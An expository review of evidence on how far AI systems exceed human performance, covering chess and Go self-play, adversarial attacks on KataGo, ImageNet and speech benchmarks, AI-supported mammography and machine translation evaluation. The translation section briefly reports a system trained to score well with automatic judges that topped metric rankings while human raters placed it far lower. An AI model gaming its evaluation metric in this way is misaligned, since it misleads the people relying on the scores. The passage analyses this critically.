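Estimates for Go require a similar chain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) rated the program KataGo at about 4500 when it examines 512 positions per move, against 3845 for the top human. They started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would win at least 90% of games against the best person alive, then added up the rating gaps between it and KataGo. The 20 wins alone support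 only a win rate above about 83%. The chain also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C, and this later proved false for KataGo.

### Overshoot without self-play

Chess programs were already far better than people when AlphaZero learned the game by self-play. Deep Blue and older versions of Stockfish relied on search. Such a program considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, and scores the position at the end of each line. The score is a weighted sum of features that experts chose, such as the pieces each side has left, king safety and pawn structure. The program then picks the move with the best outcome against the strongest replies. Alpha-beta pruning lets it abandon a line as soon as it has proved that another is at least as good.

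Faster computers made this method stronger by letting it examine more positions. The leading program on the Swedish list ran on a 4 MHz processor in 1984 and a 1,200 MHz one in 2006. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second in its match against AlphaZero, which examined 80,000. By the end of 2016, a year before AlphaZero's debut, the top program on the list was rated 3366. That is 484 points above Carlsen's record, enough for an expected score of about 94% against him at his peak. Programs can therefore overshoot human level by a large margin without self-play.

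AlphaZero's results against Stockfish correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo points, although frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess. Older methods had already covered most of the distance between the best human player and AlphaZero. Self-play mainly reduced the human work involved, because the same algorithm took hours to match programs that experts had refined for decades in each of three games.

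Playing engines against each other has also long been useful for testing. Pohl checks new versions of Stockfish by playing each one 3,000 times against the latest official release. People write the changes, and the games show which ones help. This kind of testing requires an automatic way to judge the results, but the program doesn't have to teach itself.

### Diplomacy and the problem of conventions

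In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They all give orders at the same time, and an attack often succeeds only if a neighbouring unit supports it with an order that matches exactly. Players need temporary allies, so playing well depends partly on doing what others expect. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk to each other.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA by self-play, with no human data. They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked before the games that counted. DORA won 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. Self-play worked even though two-player Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn.

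In the seven-player game, however, a lone DORA playing six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored about 11%, below the equal share of 14.3%. A lone SearchBot playing six copies of DORA scored only 1.1%. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did poorly against each other's copies. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, and 3.2% was the score with the roles reversed.

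Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game having several equilibria. If everyone expects France to attack and Austria to support, that arrangement is stable, and so is the reverse. Self-play settles on one set of conventions, but nothing steers it towards the set that people use. They also trained a program by self-play starting from networks trained on human games, and it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, about two and a half times an equal share. The human data helped because it led self-play to conventions that the other players shared.

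SearchBot is a program that imitates people, so the DORA experiment is indirect evidence about human opponents. However, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) cites similar failures with human partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It also gives the more extreme example of programs that learn to cooperate by exchanging free-form messages among themselves, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English. It proposes penalising a program for moving too far from a model of human play. Self-play alone is therefore not enough for overshoot where success depends on working with people.

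### What self-play needs

A self-play system needs rules exact enough for a computer to calculate the result of each move. Otherwise the system gets better at a simulation that differs from the real task, which is a concern with self-play in simulated traffic.

The simulation must also be fast, because the system learns from a huge number of games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a simulator for an online strategy game that runs more than 40 million frames a second on one graphics chip. After seven days of training on four such chips, their program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Sokota and colleagues also credit part of Ataraxos's low cost to a simulator that performs millions of updates a second. They expect their method to work for many other strategic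 problems if someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

The result also has to be clear. Straka and colleagues rewarded their program only for winning, while the Dota 2 program also received rewards for intermediate steps. Such rewards make learning easier, but they reintroduce human opinion, and a system can learn to collect them without getting better at winning.

Self-play is simplest with two players whose interests are completely opposed. If the players take turns on each side, any equilibrium strategy guarantees at least an even result on average, whatever the opponent does, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds. With more players that guarantee disappears, but self-play can still succeed. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players need no allies.

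### Superhuman on average, beatable by a trick

A perfect equilibrium strategy would have no weaknesses to exploit, but real programs only approximate one. Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training *adversaries*, programs trained solely to beat it. An adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies.

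The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, by inducing it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

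Training this second adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best people. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

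KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. That stopped the original adversary, but not retrained ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the updated KataGo and two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns improving against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new program using a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the original type caused the weakness. The table gives the win rates of ring attacks trained against each defence.

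| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. One new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Each defence also worked well against attacks it had already faced. But the defences generalised poorly, and small changes to the ring that hardly matter to a person were enough to defeat the program again. Searching 512 positions per move, the December 2023 version also lost 91% of games to an unrelated trick in which it needlessly gave away two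 stones.

Changing the type of network did not remove the flaw, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself has the same weaknesses as its opponent. If neither copy can attack a ring, neither loses for building one, and the mistake never shows up in the results. DORA had a similar weakness in two-player Diplomacy, where it beat top players but lost about 90% of games to a program trained to exploit it.

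Elo ratings cannot represent this kind of weakness. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A system that gives each player a single number cannot reproduce that cycle. KataGo's estimated lead of 655 points over the best person describes its results against opponents trying to play good Go, and is almost no use for predicting how it will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

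## Learning from labelled data: images, speech and measured outcomes

Most systems that recognise images or speech have learned from *labels*, the answers that people attached to examples, whereas AlphaZero learned from the results of its own games. Training rewards such a system for matching the labels, including the wrong ones. If 30% of labellers would mistake a certain sidewinder for a horned viper, the system that best fits their labels gives "horned viper" a probability of 30%. If most would make that mistake, the system learns to prefer the wrong name. Training on a million more photographs labelled by the same people would bring the system closer to their judgement but wouldn't correct their errors.

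With abundant labels, AI should therefore reach roughly the level of the people who labelled the data. It could surpass them if their mistakes average out, or if the labels record actual outcomes rather than people's judgments.

### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that each labeller answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

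0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A majority vote of five people is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. A system that learned from all 25 and always gave their most common answer would be right more often than any of them.

The gain depends on labellers making independent mistakes. Suppose instead that they all share a misconception that makes them wrong on 20% of questions, and that each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each labeller still scores 70%, but a majority vote cannot score above 80%, no matter how many labellers take part.

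In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in chess. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess, discarded those involving players rated above a cutoff, and trained a neural network to continue the written record of a game. They didn't give the network the rules or show it a board.

A setting called temperature controls how the network uses its predicted probabilities to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts the players in its data would, blunders included. Its expected result is then the average of theirs, which cannot be better than the best player's. Near zero, it always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among those players.

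At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, even though its data included all the other two networks' games. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. Consistent with this, moves in the same position varied less in the data with the higher cutoff. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions in which an individual player might blunder.

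The two successful networks surpassed the people they learned from but were still far below master strength. Zhang and colleagues stress that they showed a model removing errors, and they offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. This mechanism could produce overshoot as defined here only if the data came from people near the top of the human range who make different mistakes from one another.

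### ImageNet and the person behind the 5.1%

Systems tested on ImageNet sort photographs into 1,000 categories. ImageNet's makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category and paid online workers to pick out the pictures that fit it. In the annual contest that began in 2010, a system made five guesses per picture and was right if any matched the label.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image recognisers took more than 14 years to get from an early system, developed in 1998, to untrained human level in 2012, and three more years to reach trained human level. The untrained level is the median score, 81%, of five people who tried the task. The trained level comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gives an error rate of about 5.1% for the best trained annotators and 6.7% for Google's best system of 2014. AI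 Impacts traces the 5.1% to a single annotator who labelled 1,500 pictures.

With 1,500 pictures, chance alone could move that figure by about 1.1 points in either direction. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that the first system credited with beating people, built by Microsoft, had an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015. Its lead of 0.16 points was much too small to show that it was better than even this one person. Microsoft's 3.6% in December 2015 was a clearer win on the contest's terms.

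Those terms favoured machines. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be sure to score. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) allowed one guess and accepted any category that experts judged to be present. Five people trained for the task, wrote a 400-page labelling guide, and then labelled 2,000 pictures over four weeks. Half of the pictures came from ImageNet and half from a newer test set built in the same way. The table shows the share that the best model and the best person got right.

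| | ImageNet | Newer test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, all categories | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Best person, all categories | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Best model, objects only | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Best person, objects only | 99.1% | 99.8% |

Shankar and colleagues describe the latest models of 2020 as on par with their best labeller, although this person beat the best model on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin. All five of their labellers beat the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points. So parity with trained people came about five years later on this stricter test than on the contest's test.

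Dogs were an exception. Based on the figures, the best model identified about 92% of the dog pictures, while the five people each identified between 75% and 87%. Shankar and colleagues note that ImageNet's dog labels come from Flickr captions, which the dogs' owners often wrote. Owners usually know the breed, so the models had learned from people who knew more than an ordinary annotator. Lack of practice could also explain the result, since the labellers had only a few months to learn 118 breeds. The sample had only about 118 dog pictures, so the model's lead over the best person could also be chance.

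### What the newer test set showed

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built the newer test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. With one guess per picture, models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. The best model's score fell from 83% to 72%. With five guesses, it fell from 96% to 90%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

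Later models gained about 1.1 points on the new set for every point they gained on the old one, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If researchers had tuned their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models performed poorly under the change.

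*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to pictures that contain several valid categories, which are more common in the new set. If a picture labelled "laptop" also shows a desk, a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when Shankar and colleagues gave credit for every valid category, the models still lost 5 to 8 points, while no person's score fell by as much as one point.

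More data did not close the gap. The best model in the comparison, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, scored 95.5% on the original set and still lost about 6 points. A strong model trained without those pictures scored 93.6% on the original set and lost 5 points.

### Did the models inherit the labellers' mistakes?

Image models can become more accurate than the labels they learn from. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected more careful human labels for the test pictures and found that some models' answers matched them better than the original labels did. Those models had learned from labels of the same kind as the originals, so averaging over many labels had presumably removed some of the mistakes.

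Averaging should not remove mistakes that labellers share, and a more recent check suggests that it didn't. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, based on trained annotators relabelling all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels scored at most 1.2 points higher under the new labels, while multimodal language models, which learn from much broader collections of text and images, scored 5 to 6 points higher.

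The pattern is clearer when the pictures are divided by whether the old label was right. EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained model in the comparison, was far better overall than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but did worse where the old label was wrong. EVA-02 named a correct category for 97% of the pictures with a correct old label and 34% of those with a wrong one, while GPT-5.4 did so for 81% and 44%.

The published scores also put a lower limit on how often EVA-02 repeated the old key's mistakes. It agreed with the old key on about 43,940 pictures. At most 42,570 of those matches could be correct answers on correctly labelled pictures, so it gave the same wrong answer as the key on at least about 1,370. That is a third of the 4,150 mislabelled pictures that contained any ImageNet category, and about as many of them as EVA-02 got right.

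Some of these matches may be look-alikes that any system would confuse, such as the two vipers. The annotators could also see multimodal models' suggestions while checking their work, which may have tilted the new labels towards such models and weakens the comparison with GPT-5.4. Even so, the results fit the voting example, in which a larger crowd corrects individual mistakes but not shared misconceptions.

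ImageNet leaves little room to measure how far models surpass people. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one leading model made on a version of the test that accepts several labels. A panel of five threw out 298 because the model was right, the case was unclear or the label was faulty. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes would be obvious to a person, so the model still had real errors to fix.

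By 2026, the errors that models shared were mostly due to wrong labels in ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found 1,892 pictures that all 66 models in one group got "wrong", and 61% of those with a settled new annotation had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything that was there. The best people scored above 97%, and above 99% on objects, so no system could beat them by more than about 3 points. ImageNet can therefore be used to measure how quickly AI approached trained people, but not a large lead over them.

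### Telephone speech

Speech recognition has a similar history, except that the human score changed too. Researchers measure accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. One part of the standard test, Switchboard, contains telephone conversations between strangers on a set topic. The other, CallHome, contains calls between friends and relatives.

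In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on both. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured human performance by including the test recordings in a professional transcription service's weekly work without comment, so the system was compared with professionals doing their routine job. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected it.

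IBM researchers thought the human error rate looked high, because earlier literature had put it at 4%. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), three experienced transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of the three had a slightly lower error rate than Microsoft's professionals on Switchboard and a 40% lower one on CallHome. IBM's new system made fewer errors than Microsoft's on both, but more than this transcriber.

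| Word error rate | Switchboard: people | Switchboard: system | CallHome: people | CallHome: system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2016 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| IBM, 2017 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 10.3% |

Both results can be correct, because Microsoft compared its system with typical professionals, while IBM compared its system with the best of a small, careful group. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so a system could learn their voices before the test. They call parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

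Speech recognition also shows signs of averaging. Most of the training transcripts were made quickly, and earlier research on different recordings had found an error rate of 9.6% between transcribers working that way. Xiong and colleagues observe that their system, with an error rate of 5.8%, was much more accurate than the transcripts it had learned from. Typing slips and misheard words vary from one transcriber to another, so a system trained on thousands of hours of speech can average many of them out.

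The reference transcripts contained errors too. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct them and fixed several scoring rules, including one that could count a mistake in a contraction such as "I'm" twice. These changes cut the measured error rate of a later IBM system from 4.6% to 2.3%, so about half of its apparent errors had come from the test. The best two commercial services that used human transcribers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

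Human transcribers often leave out stutters and filler words on purpose, which raises their error rate. Faria and colleagues therefore also measured the share of words in each transcript that were correct, ignoring omissions. The IBM system still led, 98.1% to 97.5%. Unlike the human services, it received the audio already divided into utterances, which gave it an advantage.

This is a modest overshoot, about six years after parity was first announced. As of 2026, it supports only the narrow conclusion that machines have passed commercial transcribers on telephone conversations in American English between strangers, most of whose voices were already familiar to the machines. It does not settle how machines compare with the most careful transcribers, or with people transcribing conversations between relatives, where people were well ahead in 2017. We can learn little more from Switchboard,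 because a system with a 2.3% error rate has almost no room left to improve.

### Labels taken from the world

In some fields, labels come from later outcomes or instrument measurements rather than human opinion. For example, the label for today's weather forecast is tomorrow's weather. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on nearly four decades of reconstructed weather records, beat the leading physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested in 2023. Its training targets did not include forecasters' past mistakes, so it was not trained to repeat them.

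AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, similarly learned to predict a protein's shape from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment. In a blind contest in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results. Laboratories had published fewer than 200,000 structures, while ImageNet had more than a million labelled training pictures. The number of labels therefore doesn't explain why AlphaFold 2 went so far beyond human judgement, although it also had plenty of unlabelled data from large collections of protein sequences without known structures.

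Neither weather forecasting nor protein structure prediction gives a crossing time like those for chess or ImageNet, because the main rival was a physical simulation in weather and a laboratory experiment in protein structure. No expert could work out a large protein's shape from its sequence by eye with comparable accuracy. Comparing a model's predictions with experimental structures also cannot show that the model is more accurate than the experiments.

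Medical images can have either kind of label. Suppose a radiologist finds nothing on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the woman is diagnosed with cancer a year later. A system trained on radiologists' verdicts would learn to call that image healthy, while one trained on later diagnoses would learn to look for whatever the radiologist missed. Outcome labels still depend partly on human judgement, because doctors decide whom to send for further tests. Some cancers that everyone overlooks therefore stay in the data as healthy.

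A Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI shows the size of the difference. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts both the cancers found at screening and the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, found 73.8% of the total. Training labels based on the radiologists' verdicts would have marked the other 26.2% as healthy.

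With AI support, screening found 80.5% of cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in detection was larger for women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read. Screening found 71.1% of their cancers with AI support and 60% without it.

The rate of interval cancers improved less. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and much less from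 reducing the number that surfaced before the next screening. Without screening, some of the extra cancers might have appeared years later, and others might never have caused harm.

The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI sorted mammograms by whether one radiologist or two should read them. The 80.5% therefore measures how radiologists performed with AI, and the AI alone might have done better or worse.

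## Machine translation: abundant text, no cheap test of quality

Machine translation also has plenty of human examples to learn from, because parliaments, the United Nations and film subtitlers have produced many millions of sentences paired with translations. But judging a new translation takes someone who reads both languages well. If abundant data were enough for AI to far surpass people, machine translations should already be far better than human ones.

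### How to score a translation

Take the German sentence "Das neue Medikament linderte ihre Schmerzen nicht". A professional translates it as "The new drug did not relieve her pain", and two programs offer alternatives:

- A: "The new drug did relieve her pain."
- B: "The new medicine failed to ease her pain."

A is badly wrong and B is fine. BLEU, for many years the standard automatic metric, compares each with the professional's version, called the reference:

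BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and b lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. All 7 of A's words match, as do 5 of its 6 pairs, 3 of its 5 triples and 1 of its 4 four-word sequences. With b at 0.87, A scores 0.52. B shares no sequence longer than two words with the reference, so it scores 0. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where such accidents partly cancel out, but a system still loses points whenever it makes a good choice that the reference translator didn't make.

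Learned metrics are neural networks trained to predict the scores that people gave to earlier translations. They can treat "medicine" and "drug" as meaning much the same here. Some need no reference translation, and these can give high scores to text in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, used such metrics to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them incorrectly. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in the wrong language, nearly all of them in fluent Russian. The researchers also compared three metrics with people's preferences between translations of the same passage, and each metric matched those preferences only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

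The flaws in these metrics matter more when developers train a system to score well on them, because an unreliable metric mostly teaches the system to raise its score. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares systems every year on newly collected texts. In 2025 a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was rewarded in training for high scores from automatic judges, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human raters placed it considerably lower (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They gave its translations from English to Egyptian Arabic 3.2 points out of 100, against 77.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, and metrics that don't take the target language into account would probably not detect this.

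Researchers trust professional annotation most. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), translators mark every error, classify it and rate it as minor or major. A common scheme deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so it would deduct five for A's missing "not". WMT now mostly uses a simpler, related method called Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

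But even an expert can miss an error. The German "ihre" can mean "her" or "their". If the previous sentence was about a group of patients, then A, B and the reference are all wrong, and a rater who sees only this sentence can't tell. A strict rater might also mark B down for "failed to", which isn't literally in the German. Rating is also slow. For English to Japanese in 2025, raters made 7,182 judgements at an average of 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours. On the passages that every rater scored, the correlation between two raters was only 0.28.

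### The parity claim of 2018

In 2016 Google began replacing a system that joined stored phrases with a neural network that processed the whole sentence. For *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), bilingual people rated translations of 500 sampled sentences from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. This one change of method closed about 60% of the gap between the old system and human translators, at least on isolated and fairly simple sentences.

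Eighteen months later, Microsoft researchers announced that they had closed the rest of the gap for news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences from WMT's 2017 test, and their scores for Microsoft's best system did not differ significantly from those for a newly commissioned professional translation.

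Two teams then reran the comparison under stricter conditions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between the Microsoft output and the human version, either one sentence at a time or as whole articles. Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
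|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, the machine scored higher than the human translators, but the difference could have been due to chance. The humans scored significantly higher when raters judged whole articles. Some mistakes are noticeable only when sentences are read together. In one article, the machine gave the same phone service three different English names, each of which might look acceptable alone.

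Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at where the test sentences came from. Half of the "Chinese" text had been translated from English for the test. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, so it is easier to translate. Raters significantly preferred the human translation of sentences originally written in Chinese, but showed no significant preference on the others. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did.

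Microsoft's result was correct by its own definition, but that definition made parity easier to declare with fewer or less careful raters, because a significant difference was then harder to find. The same problem recurred with WMT's 2020 translations, when less expert raters ranked some systems above human translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, then had professionals apply MQM to the same translations. From English to German, the best system lost about 2.0 points per passage, while two professional translations lost 0.75 and 0.91.

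### Machines against agency translators

The human lead then shrank. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tracks how the human reference ranked each year when WMT's raters used MQM. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. In English to German, the only pair that appears in all three years, the human translations ranked first and third of 16 in 2022, first of 13 in 2023, and sixth and ninth of 19 in 2024.

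By 2025 WMT had met the main objections of 2018, with original source texts and raters who saw whole documents or long extracts. Its ESA scores are comparable only within a row:

| Languages | Human translation | Best system | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Translators or linguists |
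| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Selected crowd workers |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | University group |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Selected crowd workers |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | University group |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Selected crowd workers |
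| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Translators or linguists |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | University group |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Selected crowd workers |

Professional translators rated two more language pairs with MQM. For Japanese to Chinese, the human translation ranked first. For English to Korean, it statistically tied with two systems. Altogether, human translations were in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs that had one, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of all 16 pairs.

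The choice of raters may again have mattered. Human translations reached the top group in five of the six pairs where WMT used professional translators or linguists with experience of such evaluations, but in only one of the other nine. Different raters worked on different languages, so the languages could explain the pattern. But it also fits Toral and colleagues' 2018 finding that professionals notice faults other bilingual readers miss.

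The human translators in these comparisons were agency professionals, who are some way below the best human translators. Kocmi and colleagues warn that these reference translations can contain errors and don't necessarily get the editing that a sworn or published translation does. Two AI judges gave the English to Russian reference the lowest average score of the 13 they assessed, so its weakness may explain much of the system's 13-point lead there. The 2023 Chinese to English reference, for the same language pair as the Microsoft dispute, is an extreme case. It ranked twelfth of 16, and Kim and colleagues report that raters found errors in 87% of its passages. Beating a weak human baseline like this one reveals little about how a system compares with the best translators.

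Scarce data seems to hold machines back in some languages, but not predictably. Even Gemini scored ten points below the human translator into Icelandic, and the next-best system scored nineteen below. But Gemini scored higher than the human into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little training text. The Maasai scores mean almost nothing, because raters rejected nearly everything, including the human translation. Systems asked for Maasai often produced Swahili.

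Literary text received the highest machine scores in 2025, and speech, which relied on faulty automatic transcripts, received the lowest. The best system translating into Estonian scored 96.8 on literature and 71.0 on speech. But the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that when raters mark errors, a technically clean translation can score well even if it loses the author's voice. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) shows how much the rating method matters. Students who picked the best and worst of several versions preferred professional human translations to the best AI ones about 82% of the time. When students marked errors under MQM instead, the figure was about 42%. Professional translators using a simple rating scale preferred the human version about 94% of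 the time.

In 2026 people regained the lead, though the comparison was uneven. Kanojia and colleagues reanalysed WMT's human ratings and found that translations written by people from scratch had the highest average of 44 entries. Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs covered, and three of those six were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where people had led in 2025. Machine translations corrected by people came eighth when ratings were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over documents.

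The type of text made a large difference. Kanojia and colleagues entered their own selection of machine translations, which ranked thirteenth by passage. On the same passages, this selection matched the from-scratch human translations on software text and trailed them by 14 points on speech. Raters judged speech against the original video, while many systems worked from a transcript with mistakes.

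Human raters liked the from-scratch translations best, but the AI judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the corrected machine output higher, with a mean rank of 1.3 against 13.3. Its developers thought it might be rewarding polish or penalising translators who departed from the structure of the source. The human ratings make the penalty look the likelier explanation. A system trained to score well with this judge could learn to translate too literally.

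### How much room is there above a good professional?

The evidence that machine translation has reached a real plateau near professional level is thin. Reference translations that used to beat machine output began to lose to it, and scores bunched near the top because the tests had become easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that the best system in each language nearly always scored between 90 and 100 on WMT's 2024 test. In *North Small Translate* (2026), researchers at the AI company Cohere had people mark one system's errors on both the 2024 and 2026 tests. For widely used languages, the older test was nearly solved and the newer one was much harder. The raters and some details differed, but the older test appears to have become too easy to measure further progress.

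Perhaps there is little left to gain, because a translation can't have fewer than zero errors, whereas a chess player can always meet a stronger opponent. For most passages in 2025, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, while most of the human averages were between 78 and 93. Systems therefore have some room to improve on an agency translator, and the best have already done so to some extent, but they have much less room to improve on a careful translator with a good editor. AI has surpassed people by more in breadth and cost. No human translator could compete in 14 language pairs, and Gemini's translations of the entire main test cost about $250.

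Systems or people may also be better in ways that raters don't record, and the literary results suggest that people were. In a check on Serbian, however, Gemini still came out ahead overall when a translation researcher re-marked 40 documents, giving credit for exceptionally natural passages as well as deducting for errors. About 4% of the words in the human translation earned that credit, slightly more than in Gemini's. This was one person's judgement of one agency's work.

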